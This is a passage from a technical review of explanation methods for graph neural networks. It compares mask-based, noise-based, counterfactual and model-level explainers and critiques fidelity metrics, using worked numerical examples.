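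He, Mishne and colleagues propose a variant that doesn't average over each node's neurons. They tested it on a network that predicts how far a node is from the nearest infected one, where the correct explanation is the shortest path from an infected node. Their search found 99.07% of these paths, against 91.12% for the approximate search, in about the same time. They call it exact, but that seems true only of how it scores a walk. The search keeps only the best partial walk at each node, and when states are vectors, that partial walk need not be part of the best complete one.

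The table compares the methods.

| Method | Work for each new prediction | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Edge gradients | One backward pass | A small change in an edge's weight indicates the effect of removing it |
| GNNExplainer | A new optimisation | A partly masked graph can stand in for a subgraph |
| PGExplainer | One pass through a trained network | Edges can be drawn independently |
| GraphMask | One pass through trained gates | The new graph resembles the training data |
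| SubgraphX | Many runs of the GNN | The reason is a connected subgraph |
| GNN-LRP | A backward calculation for each walk, or a search | The propagation rule divides relevance sensibly |

### When a learned mask follows the sign of a gradient

He, Mishne and colleagues show that GNNExplainer can give nearly the same explanation as an edge gradient, which looks much simpler. They start with a network that adds up messages and sorts nodes into two classes. Let $z$ be the output before it becomes a probability, with positive values favouring the predicted class.

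For a network with one linear layer, the subgraph with the highest mutual information provably contains exactly the edges that contribute positively to $z$. If three edges contribute 5, 0.1 and −2, the best mask is 1, 1 and 0. The mask gives the first two edges the same value although one contributes fifty times as much. It also doesn't distinguish edges that count against the class from irrelevant edges, because the size penalty pushes irrelevant edges to 0 too.

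A second result applies to deeper networks, one edge at a time. The best mask value for an edge is 1 if the gradient of $z$ with respect to the edge's weight is positive for every weight between 0 and 1, and 0 if the gradient is always negative, because the probability of the predicted class then only rises or only falls as the weight increases.

The condition is strong, so the researchers checked how often it holds. They trained GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to five layers on eight real datasets and lowered each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05. Few gradients changed sign when the task was to label nodes, but almost all did when the task was to label whole graphs. The result therefore can't directly explain GNNExplainer's behaviour on molecules, where the task is usually to label the whole graph.

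The researchers also compared the masks with a simple rule, Positive Gradients, which gives an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. They used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of scores match apart from their overall size, with 1 being a perfect match. The similarity was 0.998 in a task where a one-layer network decided whether a node had more red or blue neighbours, and 0.85 for the four-layer infection network. The 0.85 is less impressive than it looks, because two masks that each keep eight of ten edges always have a similarity of at least 0.75.

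In the red-and-blue task, the theory also suggested a way to recover the missing negative evidence. When the researchers used GNNExplainer to explain the opposite class, it marked the edges that counted against the original prediction. Subtracting this second mask from the first gave scores with a similarity of 0.97 to the raw gradients.

The analysis treats edges individually, so it explains little about combinations of edges. In molecule A both gradients are zero at full weight, so Positive Gradients would keep neither bond, whereas GNNExplainer would keep one. He, Mishne and colleagues also leave methods that train a shared network, such as PGExplainer, to future work. Something similar may be true of PGExplainer, which has the same objective, but the analysis does not establish this. For GNNExplainer, it makes sense to run the gradient rule first, since it takes almost no compute, and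 then check whether the learned mask adds anything.

The researchers prove that when masks treat each layer separately, as GraphMask's do, an edge's gradient in a linear network equals the effect of deleting the edge from that layer. In the four-walk example, deleting the message from $a$ to $v$ in the second layer lowers the output by 4, and the gradient is also 4. This no longer holds if the edge has one weight $\omega$ for both layers and both directions. The walk $v \to a \to v$ then uses the edge twice, so the output is $4 + 3\omega + \omega^2$. At $\omega = 1$ the gradient is 5, but deleting the edge still lowers the output by 4.

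### How stable are the masks?

Random starting values can affect the final mask even for edges that have no effect on the prediction. Only the two penalties change the mask value of such an edge. He, Mishne and colleagues show that the entropy penalty has zero gradient at 0.5 and pushes values on either side away from it. In a graph with 20 edges and the default settings above, the two penalties balance at a mask value of about 0.525, so an irrelevant edge that starts at 0.55 drifts up and one that starts at 0.45 drifts down. Using the same starting values every time would make repeated runs agree, but only because they share an arbitrary start.

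In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) tested GNNExplainer's feature masks. They trained GCNs, GATs and GINs to distinguish two kinds of random graph with 300 nodes. Erdős–Rényi graphs have edges placed at random, while Barabási–Albert graphs grow node by node, with new nodes more likely to attach to well-connected ones. Each node had four features: its degree (number of edges), its neighbours' average degree, how densely its neighbours are connected to each other, and its core number. A node's core number is the largest $k$ for which it belongs to a group whose members all have at least $k$ edges within the group.

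Every network classified the graphs perfectly, but each feature's importance changed with the architecture, the number of layers, the size of the node states and the random seed. Only the density of connections among neighbours was consistently unimportant. Feature importance varied similarly in graph networks trained to distinguish randomised versions of four real networks, including one of US airports and one of human proteins.

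They find the variation between seeds particularly alarming. However, each new seed also meant a newly trained GNN, which may have used different features. In that case, a faithful explanation should change too. They accept that the GNN, GNNExplainer, or both could be responsible. Separating the two would require running GNNExplainer repeatedly on one fixed network.

The study also faults GNNExplainer for not ranking degree first, arguing that the two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degrees. This criticism is less convincing, because core number may also distinguish the classes very well. The setting $m = 3$ suggests that each new node in a Barabási–Albert graph brings three edges, so nearly every node would have a core number of exactly 3, while core numbers vary in an Erdős–Rényi graph. The high importance of core number could therefore be faithful to the model, even though the researchers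 found it implausible.

Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, tested stability differently. They ran several methods with five random seeds and measured how well the edge rankings matched annotated edges in molecules. On a scale from 0 to 100, GNNExplainer's score had a standard deviation of 0.08 to 2.37 points, depending on the dataset, while PGExplainer's was at most 0.35. But a stable score doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. In molecule A, a method that picked a different bond each time would still get the same score if both bonds were annotated.

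Changes to the input graph are another problem. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, found that an attacker can disrupt the explanations by altering the graph. An attacker looks for the most damaging change, so this result doesn't show how much ordinary data errors affect explanations.

### Noise instead of masks, and groups instead of edges

NICE addresses a side effect of masking. Multiplying a message by a number below 1 removes some of its information but also shrinks it, and the GNN may react to the size alone. If one message accounts for 20% of the total squared length of all messages in a layer, multiplying it by 0.5 cuts its squared length to a quarter and reduces the total by 15%. Luo, Yin and colleagues found that this shrinkage persisted or grew from layer to layer. It occurred even when they masked graphs according to the annotated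 edges, so a badly learned mask can't be the only cause.

Their alternative mixes each message $m$ with noise $\epsilon$, a vector of the same length in a random direction:

$$\tilde{m} = \sqrt{\rho}\, m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\epsilon$$

With $\rho = 1$ the message is intact, and with $\rho = 0$ it is pure noise. If $m = (3, 4)$, $\rho = 0.36$ and the noise is $(-4, 3)$, the result is $(-1.4, 4.8)$, which has length 5, the same as $m$. The squared length stays the same on average over the noise. Masking by 0.36 would instead give $(1.08, 1.44)$, with length 1.8.

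NICE learns a value of $\rho$ for every edge, keeping as few messages intact as it can while preserving the prediction. It also penalises predictions that vary with the noise. It then scores each edge by adding up gradients along the path from pure noise to the learned values, much as Integrated Gradients does starting from a black image. In the paper's own comparison, NICE matched the annotated edges better overall than the other methods.

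One of their experiments raises a doubt, though. They kept either the annotated edges or randomly chosen ones, perturbed the rest, and measured how much the prediction worsened. Both tasks concern the rings in a molecule.

| Task and edges kept | Masking | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count, annotated edges | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Rings-Count, random edges | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Rings-Max, annotated edges | 0.36 | 0.14 |
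| Rings-Max, random edges | 0.48 | 0.13 |

Luo, Yin and colleagues take the low values for noise as evidence that it keeps the GNN closer to its normal operation. But the prediction was preserved almost equally well whichever edges they kept. We can't learn much about which edges are important from a perturbation that does little harm even when applied to the supposedly important ones. Another possible explanation is that the GNN doesn't rely on the annotated edges. Messages in random directions are also unlike anything the GNN received in training, even if their length is right.

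SeeExplainer, the method of Chen and colleagues, addresses the two-bond problem by grouping edges before deleting them. It starts with the nodes that have the most edges, assigns the other nodes to these centres, and keeps splitting each group as long as the ratios of edges to nodes in its two halves add up to more than the ratio for the whole group. It then deletes each group, and each edge between groups, and keeps those whose removal lowers the output by more than removing a single edge does on average. If both bonds of molecule A are in one group, deleting that group lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the method finds them.

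The splitting rule keeps a nitro group whole because its two edges and three nodes give a ratio of 0.67, while the ratios of its parts add up to at most 0.5. But the rule cuts a ring of six atoms in half, because the ring has a ratio of 1 and the ratios of two chains of three add up to 1.33. The grouping depends only on how the graph is connected, not on which edges the GNN actually combines.

SeeExplainer has no randomly initialised mask, which removes one source of instability. Chen and colleagues report almost perfect stability, but they mean that their fidelity score stays the same when the permitted size of the explanation changes. This is expected, because the method chooses the size itself.

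## What would change a graph network's prediction, and what patterns does it look for?

An explanatory subgraph shows only which part of a graph a GNN relied on for one prediction. Counterfactual explanations show a small change to the graph that would flip the prediction. Model-level explanations show which patterns the GNN associates with a whole class of graphs, usually with an artificial graph that the GNN assigns strongly to that class, and sometimes with a rule.

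The two toxic molecules discussed earlier show how a counterfactual differs from a subgraph. In molecule A, either bond was enough for the prediction, so flipping it means deleting both. Deleting one bond is enough in molecule B, because the prediction needed both. GNNExplainer instead gives one bond for A and two for B.

### CF-GNNExplainer: deleting as few edges as possible

*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) looks for the fewest edge deletions that change a node's predicted class. Like GNNExplainer, it learns a mask over the edges near the node, but it tries to change the prediction rather than preserve it. Before testing a candidate, it rounds each mask value to 0 or 1 and recalculates every node's degree, so that it tests actual deletions instead of only weakening the messages sent along edges.

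The loss has one term for the prediction and one for the size of the change:

$$L = \mathbf{1}[\text{class unchanged}]\cdot \log p + \beta\, d$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the GNN still assigns to the original class, and $d$ is the number of deleted edges. The first term falls as $p$ falls and becomes zero once the predicted class has changed.

Lucic and colleagues set $\beta = 0.5$. Suppose the intact graph has $p = 0.9$, one deletion lowers this to 0.6, and a second deletion flips the class. The losses are $\ln 0.9 = -0.11$, then $\ln 0.6 + 0.5 = -0.01$, and finally $0 + 1 = 1$, so the only candidate that flips the class has the highest loss. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2022) points out this weakness, that the graph with the lowest loss may be the original one. In practice, the program runs the GNN on every candidate, stores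 the smallest set of deletions that has flipped the class so far, and returns that set after 500 steps, so it doesn't rely on the loss to pick the answer.

Lucic and colleagues tested the method on three artificial datasets. Each is a large graph with small patterns, called motifs, attached to it. A GCN predicts whether a node belongs to a motif.

| | Rings | Grids | Houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer: no counterfactual found | 21% | 7% | 39% |
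| CF-GNNExplainer: average edges deleted | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Random deletions: no counterfactual found | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random deletions: average edges deleted | 4.7 | 9.1 | 503 |
| Deleting GNNExplainer's top five edges: prediction unchanged | 57% | 40% | 81% |

The counterfactuals are small, and for nodes in motifs, at least 94% of them delete only edges inside the motif. Random deletions changed the prediction for every node, so each node has some set of deletions that works. The failures in the first row therefore come from the search, not the graphs.

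The last row shows that an important subgraph is a poor guide to what would change a prediction. Deleting the five edges that GNNExplainer ranked highest often left the prediction the same. Lucic and colleagues acknowledge that GNNExplainer wasn't designed to find edges whose deletion changes a prediction.

### Adding edges, and impossible molecules

Some predictions can't be flipped by deleting connections. In *ATEX-CF*, Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe an artificial loan dataset in which an applicant needs an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 and three connections, so the model rejects her. Deleting connections would move her further from the threshold, but adding one would get her approved. Additions can also show that a prediction depends on the absence of a structure, such as the house in the earlier grid-and-house dataset.

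Allowing edge additions as well as deletions makes the search much larger. A molecule with 20 atoms and 20 bonds has 190 pairs of atoms, so there are 20 possible deletions and 170 possible additions. For changes of exactly two edges, the number of candidates rises from 190 with deletions alone to 17,955 with both. In Cora, which has 2,708 documents, a single added edge could go in more than 3.6 million places.

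Many of these edits produce molecules that can't exist. Ethanol has two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom in a chain, with hydrogen atoms attached. Adding a bond between the oxygen and the far carbon takes one edit, but it gives the carbon five bonds instead of its normal four and the oxygen three instead of its normal two. Getting a real molecule, ethylene oxide, also requires removing a hydrogen atom from each. The smallest change to the graph is therefore smaller than any change a chemist could make, and a GNN may give an arbitrary answer for the impossible molecule that results.

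One solution is to search only among valid molecules. MACCS, one of the methods in the survey by Prado-Romero and colleagues, writes each molecule as a string in the SELFIES notation. It inserts, deletes and replaces symbols in ways that yield valid molecules, then keeps those that resemble the original but get a different prediction. This works only for molecules, because other kinds of graph have no such notation.

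### What the survey found

Prado-Romero and colleagues reviewed fifteen methods from fourteen papers. Nine can add edges as well as delete them. The five methods that explain single-node labels can only make deletions, so none of them could have helped Alice at that time.

The survey also compares several methods on the same data. One dataset contains 2,039 molecules, averaging 24 atoms and 26 bonds, labelled by whether they cross the blood-brain barrier. The table shows how often each method changed a GCN's prediction and how many edits separated the resulting graph from the original.

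| Method | Predictions flipped | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to 5% of atom pairs | 85% | 31 |
| Most similar real molecule of the other class | 100% | 28 |
| MACCS | 40% | 11 |
| CF² (removes an explanatory subgraph) | 85% | 26 |
| MEG (a reinforcement-learning agent edits the molecule) | 51% | 269 |
| CLEAR (a trained generator) | 87% | about 27,000 |

Random changes flipped predictions about as often as the best of the trained methods. This suggests the GCN often changes its prediction when the edited graph no longer looks like a molecule, so a flip alone is weak evidence that a method has found the reason for a prediction. CF² needed about as many edits as the average molecule has bonds. The two numbers are also close on the survey's other two datasets, so CF² may be deleting almost everything.

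Looking up the most similar real molecule did surprisingly well. It always works if the dataset contains a molecule that the GCN puts in the other class, and the result is certain to be a molecule that exists. But 28 edits is too many for a chemist to tell which difference mattered. MACCS found much closer molecules, but it succeeded less than half the time.

The results were very different for brain networks, where all graphs have the same 116 nodes. Random changes never flipped a prediction, while a heuristic that adds and removes edges flipped every prediction with about ten edits, in graphs with about 656 edges. The classifier was a set of rules about particular brain regions, not a GNN. Comparing a method with random edits is easy and shows whether a given classifier's predictions are hard to flip.

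### ATEX-CF: borrowing edits from attacks

An adversarial attack on a GNN is a small change to the graph designed to make the GNN give a wrong answer. Finding such a change is the same search problem as finding a counterfactual, and attackers usually solve it by adding edges. Zhang and colleagues therefore use an existing attack, GOttack, to propose edges to add. GOttack learns which structural roles, such as the centre of a star, are most likely to mislead the GNN when a node in that role is connected to the target.

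ATEX-CF then works as follows:

1. Collect the additions that GOttack proposes and all existing edges near the target node.
2. Give each candidate a number between −1 and 1. Above 0.5 means "add", below −0.5 means "delete", and anything in between means "leave alone".
3. Apply at most five edits, those with the largest numbers, and run the GNN.
4. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent to flip the prediction with few and plausible edits, and repeat.
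5. Drop the least important edits one at a time for as long as the prediction stays flipped.

The plausibility term penalises changes in how densely a node's neighbours are connected and changes in its degree relative to its original degree:

$$\sum_{i} \frac{|\deg'(i) - \deg(i)|}{1 + \deg(i)}$$

If Alice has three connections and links to someone who also has three, each person adds $1/4$ to this part of the penalty, for a total of 0.5. If she links to someone with 99 connections, the total is only $1/4 + 1/100 = 0.26$. This part of the penalty therefore favours links to very well-connected people, even though Zhang and colleagues want to avoid advice like "befriend a billionaire". They accept that such general measures can't catch every absurd edit, such as making a paper cite a later one.

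Across six datasets and five measures, ATEX-CF had an average rank of 2.4 among ten methods, and the next best had 4.67. It was among the slower methods. On Cora, it flipped 70% of predictions with an average of 1.8 edits when additions and deletions were penalized equally. When Zhang and colleagues set the penalty on additions too high for the method to use them, it flipped only 42%.

It is less clear whether an edit that comes from an attack counts as an explanation. Lucic and colleagues distinguish the two by intent, since attacks are meant to fool a model and counterfactuals to explain it. But the same added edge could serve either purpose. If the edit changes the GNN's prediction, the counterfactual is faithful, even when it exploits a weakness in the model. Such a counterfactual helps a developer find weaknesses, but it is much less useful to Alice, who may follow the advice only to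 find that the bank has fixed the model. Lucic and colleagues advise treating suggested changes as candidates, because what a person can do depends on the context.

### From one graph to a whole class

*Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduces GCFExplainer, which looks for a few graphs that serve as counterfactuals for many inputs, because thousands of separate counterfactuals don't give an overview. As Prado-Romero and colleagues describe it, the program explores graphs within a set number of edits of the inputs, then picks a small set that covers as many inputs as possible. Suppose it can pick two of three candidates, which are close to 50, 45 and 30 of 100 toxic molecules. If the first candidate already covers all 45 of the second's molecules but none of the third's 30, the program picks the first and third, which together cover 80. A chosen graph doesn't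 have to be the closest counterfactual for any particular molecule.

A more direct approach is to find the kind of graph that the GNN assigns most strongly to a class. For images, researchers start with noise and adjust it along the gradient until the network classifies it with high confidence as, say, a cat. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* notes that this method doesn't carry over directly to graphs, because their edges are discrete.

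*XGNN* (2020) solves the problem with reinforcement learning. The state is an unfinished graph, and each action adds an edge. The policy is itself a GNN, which a policy-gradient method trains to earn a high reward. *PAGE* (2022) writes the reward as

$$R_t = p(c \mid G_{t+1}) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Rollout}_i(G_{t+1}) + \lambda_2 R_{\text{rules}}$$

The first term is the probability that the classifier assigns to class $c$ after the new edge is added. For the second, the program completes the graph $m$ times and averages the results. This helps with patterns that the classifier recognizes only when they are nearly complete. For example, it may score five edges of a six-sided ring like any other chain, but many completions will close the ring. The last term rewards graphs that obey domain rules, such as limits on the number of bonds an atom can form.

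The agent that builds the graph is as opaque as any other policy, but this matters little because anyone can run the classifier on the finished graph and check the score. The rules are a bigger limitation. According to *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, people have to write them from domain knowledge, which is feasible for molecules but much harder for social networks.

GNNInterpreter, a later method, learns a probability for each possible node type and edge, without an agent or hand-written rules. It adjusts these probabilities by numerical optimisation until graphs drawn from them score highly for the class. An additional term keeps the graphs close to the data. The method draws each edge independently, so a pattern of several edges can easily come out incomplete. If each edge of a six-sided ring has a probability of 0.9, the ring is complete in only $0.9^6 \approx 53\%$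 of draws. As with PGExplainer, alternative patterns are also a problem. If a class has two possible patterns, the result will tend to show only one of them or a mixture.

### Choosing from realistic graphs

XGNN and GNNInterpreter search for a graph with a high score and use penalties to keep it realistic. *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (Das and Heindorf, 2026) introduces DiGNNExplainer, which instead generates realistic graphs first and then selects the one with the highest score.

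Das and Heindorf generate example graphs with diffusion models. During training, a program gradually scrambles real examples into noise, and a network learns to undo each step. The network can then turn fresh noise into new examples. Das and Heindorf train one model for each graph size from 10 to 15 nodes, using small pieces cut from the real graph. Other diffusion models generate the node features, such as an author's keywords in a network of computer-science publications. The program discards graphs with impossible links between node types. For each class, it then chooses the graph that the GNN assigns most strongly to that class from up to 1,536 candidates.

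Earlier model-level methods mostly ignored node features other than type, although GNNs often depend on them. DiGNNExplainer generates these features, but separately from the graph's structure, so it can miss patterns that combine the two, such as authors with certain keywords who share a conference. It is also slower, taking almost two hours on a small set of molecules, compared with 27 seconds for XGNN and 5 seconds for GNNInterpreter. Training the graph generator took nearly all of the two hours.

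Das and Heindorf's measurements only partly support their conclusion that DiGNNExplainer generates the most realistic graphs. On six of seven datasets, its node degrees were closer to those of real graphs than those of any of the three earlier methods. But it did worse than all three on every dataset when they compared spectra, which are numbers computed from a graph's connections that reflect its overall structure.

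### Does a high class score show what the model uses?

For each method, the same study measured the average probability that the GNN gave to the intended class and the share of expected motifs found in the generated graphs. MUTAG is a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, and BA-3Motif is a set of artificial graphs with known motifs. D4Explainer is an earlier diffusion method.

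| | MUTAG: class score | MUTAG: motifs | BA-3Motif: class score | BA-3Motif: motifs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGNN | 0.952 | 0.367 | 0.333 | 0.296 |
| GNNInterpreter | 0.780 | 0.324 | 0.485 | 0.453 |
| D4Explainer | 0.433 | 0.294 | 0.666 | 0.213 |
| DiGNNExplainer | 1.000 | 0.425 | 0.432 | 0.639 |

On BA-3Motif, the method with the highest class score found the fewest motifs. On a film dataset, another type of generator reached a class score of 0.999 but found only 36% of the motifs. Das and Heindorf take such cases as a warning that a GNN may give a high score to a graph unlike any that occurs in practice. Such a graph reveals something true about the GNN, but perhaps nothing that affects its predictions for real data.

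Das and Heindorf call the motif score "ground-truth faithfulness", but it is closer to plausibility. For the real datasets, the motifs are communities (groups of closely connected nodes) that an algorithm found in the data, whether or not the GNN uses them. For the artificial datasets, they report that the GCN was heavily biased towards the class of nodes outside any motif. On the ring dataset, which has two classes, DiGNNExplainer's graphs contained 72% of the motifs, but their average class score was 0.525. A classifier that always gave the same answer with full confidence would get 0.5. The GCN had apparently not learned to recognise the rings, so the generated graphs show patterns in the data rather than patterns the GCN uses.

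On the publication network, DiGNNExplainer's class score was 0.999, against 0.561 for the best earlier method, but it explained a different GNN, which had access to the real node features. When all methods explained a GCN without those features, DiGNNExplainer's score was 0.641.

Even a realistic graph with a high score shows only one way to belong to a class. If a GNN predicts "toxic" for molecules with either of two chemical groups, a graph with only the first group can get a perfect score without showing the second.

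### Rules that combine patterns

A logical rule can state alternatives and absences that a single graph can't. In the grid-and-house dataset, a GNN might learn to recognise the first class by the presence of exactly one of the two patterns. The rule for that class would be:

$$(\text{grid} \wedge \neg\,\text{house}) \vee (\text{house} \wedge \neg\,\text{grid})$$

A generated graph for this class might show a grid, but it couldn't show that adding a house would change the prediction. GLGExplainer and GraphTrail combine patterns from many individual graphs into rules that can include such conditions.

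As with a surrogate policy, the natural test is how often the rule and the GNN give the same answer, but a high overall rate can hide poor agreement on a rare class. Suppose a GNN labels 900 of 1,000 molecules "safe" and 100 "toxic". A rule that labels everything safe agrees with it 90% of the time. A rule that recognises only one of two toxic groups, and so misses 50 of the 100 molecules the GNN labels toxic, agrees 95% of the time. Researchers should therefore report agreement for each class, next to the score of a rule that always gives the most common answer.

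A rule also depends on the patterns it is built from. If the GNN detects a grid from one corner alone, a rule about whole grids will give the same prediction on every graph that has either a complete grid or none of its parts. The predictions will differ only on graphs that contain a corner without the rest of the grid, and the test data may not include any.

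## How can we tell whether a graph explanation is faithful?

Researchers usually test a graph explanation by removing parts of the graph and measuring how the GNN's output changes. If they built the data themselves, they can also compare the explanation with a pattern they planted in it. Either test can give a good score to a bad explanation or a bad score to a good one. Removal scores also depend on how a program implements edge removal.

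### Removing the explanation, or keeping nothing else

Two scores are standard. Fid+ (fidelity plus) removes the explanatory subgraph and measures how much the prediction changes. Fid− (fidelity minus) keeps only the subgraph and measures the same thing:

$$\text{Fid}^+ = \big|\,p(\hat{y} \mid G) - p(\hat{y} \mid G \setminus S)\,\big|, \qquad \text{Fid}^- = \big|\,p(\hat{y} \mid G) - p(\hat{y} \mid S)\,\big|$$

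Here $G$ is the whole graph, $S$ is the explanatory subgraph, and $p(\hat{y} \mid \cdot)$ is the probability of the class that the GNN originally predicted. Suppose a GNN gives a molecule a 0.9 probability of being toxic. If the probability is 0.3 without the explanatory subgraph and 0.8 with the subgraph alone, then Fid+ is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and Fid− is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. A good explanation has a high Fid+, because the prediction depends on the subgraph, and a low Fid−, because the subgraph is enough to produce the prediction.

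*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that counts only whether the predicted label is correct. If the molecule is toxic and the cut-off is 0.5, the scores in this example are 1 and 0. They would still be 1 and 0 if removing the subgraph had lowered the probability only to 0.49.

The two toxic molecules from earlier sections show why both scores are necessary.

| Molecule and explanation | Fid+ | Fid− |
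|---|---|---|
| A (either bond is enough), one bond | 0 | 0 |
| A, both bonds | 1 | 0 |
| B (both bonds are needed), one bond | 1 | 1 |
| B, both bonds | 1 | 0 |
| Either molecule, the whole graph | 1 | 0 |

For molecule B, Fid+ is the same for one bond as for both, and only Fid− shows that one bond isn't enough. For molecule A, Fid− is the same for one bond as for both, and only Fid+ differs. The last row shows that an explanation containing the whole molecule gets a perfect result on both scores, so comparing two explanations makes sense only if they are about the same size.

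### When the planted pattern isn't the model's reason

GraphXAI, a benchmark for graph explanations, generates artificial graphs with a planted pattern and scores explanations by how well they match it. This avoids removal, but it assumes the GNN bases its predictions on the planted pattern. A GNN might instead recognise a grid from one corner, as an earlier example showed.

A GNN may even ignore the planted pattern. One common dataset attaches either a five-node "house" or a five-node ring to a larger random network, and the GNN has to tell which one was attached. A house has six edges and a ring has five. If the larger networks all have the same number of edges, a GNN could get every answer right by counting the edges in the whole graph. A faithful explanation would then give every edge about the same credit and would score badly when compared with the planted house.

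Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer warned about comparing explanations with ground truth in *When Comparing to Ground Truth Is Wrong* (2021). Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), cite it for the point that a GNN can reach high accuracy by using a spurious correlation outside the annotated part of the graph.

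The correct explanation can also differ between two GNNs trained on the same data. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) built a dataset in which every graph contains two houses, and the label depends on whether they are close together or far apart. The annotated explanation consists of both houses and the shortest path between them. Five-layer GINs averaged 100% accuracy, but two-layer GINs averaged only 62%. The two-layer networks mostly haven't learned the task, so the annotated path is unlikely to be the reason for their predictions.

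Real molecules have the same problem, because their annotations come from chemists, not the network. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation should be judged against the model's behaviour, regardless of what the annotation marks. Two other benchmarks don't use planted patterns. GraphFramEx scores explanations of real-world graphs by a combination of fidelity measures, and GNNX-Bench tests how stable perturbation-based explanations are and how much they depend on the GNN's architecture.

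### Removal creates unfamiliar graphs

Fid+ can be high just because the graph that remains is unlike anything the GNN was trained on. When Zheng and colleagues set 5% of the pixels to zero, one image classifier's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 56.7%, and with 10% of the pixels gone it fell to 41.8%. For a network this sensitive to missing input, almost any explanation seems to mark something important. Fid− has the same weakness, and it is often worse because keeping only a small subgraph removes most of the graph.

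One solution is to retrain the network so that the altered inputs are familiar to it. ROAR, a method for images, removes the parts of each image that an explanation marks, trains a new network on what remains, and measures its accuracy. GInX-Eval adapts this to graphs by continuing the GNN's training on the altered graphs. A fall in accuracy should then mean that the explanation had marked useful information.

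But the shape of the removed part can reveal the label. If an explainer marks a ring in toxic molecules and a chain in safe ones, a retrained network can learn to recognise which shape is missing. Its accuracy then stays high, which makes the explanation look worse than it is. The retrained network is also not the one being explained. Suppose a GNN relies on one of two chemical groups that always occur together. Once that group is removed, the retrained network can use the other and remain accurate, so even a perfectly faithful explanation would seem worthless. In addition, ROAR requires training a new network for every explainer.

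Robust fidelity leaves the GNN unchanged and deletes fewer edges than ordinary fidelity. It deletes a random sample of the explanation's edges, or of the other edges, and averages the result over many samples. In a graph with 100 edges, 10 of them in the explanation, ordinary Fid− deletes the other 90, while robust fidelity deletes 45 if it samples half of them. Deleting 45 edges is still a large change, and much smaller changes may make the GNN's predictions unreliable.

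Zheng and colleagues therefore combine partial removal with extra training. Their method, F-Fidelity, works as follows:

1. Copy the network and train the copy a little longer on inputs with random parts missing, up to 10% of each input by default.
2. Remove a random share of the explanation (or of everything else), but never more than the same 10% of the input.
3. Measure how often the copy still predicts the correct label.

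In the example, the limit is 10 edges, so the program would delete 5 edges from the explanation or 10 from the rest. The random gaps in step 1 don't depend on any explanation, so they can't reveal what an explanation contains. One copy is therefore enough to test every explainer.

To compare the metrics, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to an explanation, which produced a series of explanations with a known order from best to worst. They then checked whether each metric recovered this order. In the hardest image test, which removed the parts that the explanation ranked highest, the rank correlation with the correct order was 0.60 for F-Fidelity, −0.20 for robust fidelity, −0.81 for ordinary fidelity and −0.99 for ROAR. I have arranged the signs so that 1 is a perfect match and −1 is an exact reversal.

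Ordinary fidelity and ROAR almost reversed the order. In most of the other tests, robust fidelity did about as well as F-Fidelity. On text, even ordinary fidelity was nearly perfect, because the classifiers handled missing words well.

These experiments cover images, time series and text, so they are only indirect evidence about graphs. F-Fidelity also tests the copy rather than the original network, and the two can differ noticeably. For example, one time-series classifier's accuracy on complete inputs rose from 82.2% to 86.4% after the extra training. Training with larger gaps makes the copy more robust but makes it agree with the original less often.

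### Padding, and scores that disagree

Some of these scores don't change when an explanation includes irrelevant edges. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a one-layer GNN that labels the node at the end of a chain. Only the edge attached to that node can affect its label. Removing that edge has the same effect on the node as removing the whole chain, so an explanation with only that edge gets the same Fid+ as one with the whole chain, even though almost all of the chain is irrelevant.

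Robust fidelity doesn't penalize padding an explanation with irrelevant edges. If it deletes each edge of the explanation with a probability of 0.3, the one relevant edge disappears in 30% of draws, however many irrelevant edges the explanation contains. Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges instead. Deleting one edge at random removes the relevant edge half the time in an explanation with two edges, but only a tenth of the time in one with ten, so padding lowers the score.

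The test used GSAT, a GNN that selects its own explanations. When the explanation grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the robust version of Fid+ rose only from 18 to 21 on a scale of 0 to 100, while the score with a fixed number of deletions fell from 54 to 34.

The same paper proves that faithfulness scores are not interchangeable, because an explanation can get the best possible result on one score and the worst possible on another, depending on the GNN, the graph and the changes each score allows. In one experiment, the researchers kept the explanations from three GNNs fixed and measured how stable the predictions were when the rest of the graph changed. They either removed random edges from the rest of the graph, or replaced it with parts of another graph and also removed some random edges. Higher scores mean more stable predictions.

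| GNN | Familiar graphs, rest replaced | Familiar graphs, edges removed | Unfamiliar graphs, rest replaced | Unfamiliar graphs, edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 | 82 | 83 | 88 |
| GSAT | 78 | 84 | 76 | 79 |
| CIGA | 65 | 73 | 85 | 86 |

Changing the kind of perturbation swaps the top two places on both sets of graphs. These swaps are weaker evidence than the proof, because the top two scores are always only 2 or 3 points apart and scores varied by 1 to 9 points between training runs. CIGA's rank changes more, from last on familiar graphs to first or second on unfamiliar ones. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that anyone who certifies an explanation as faithful, such as a bank explaining a loan decision, should have to disclose how they measured it.

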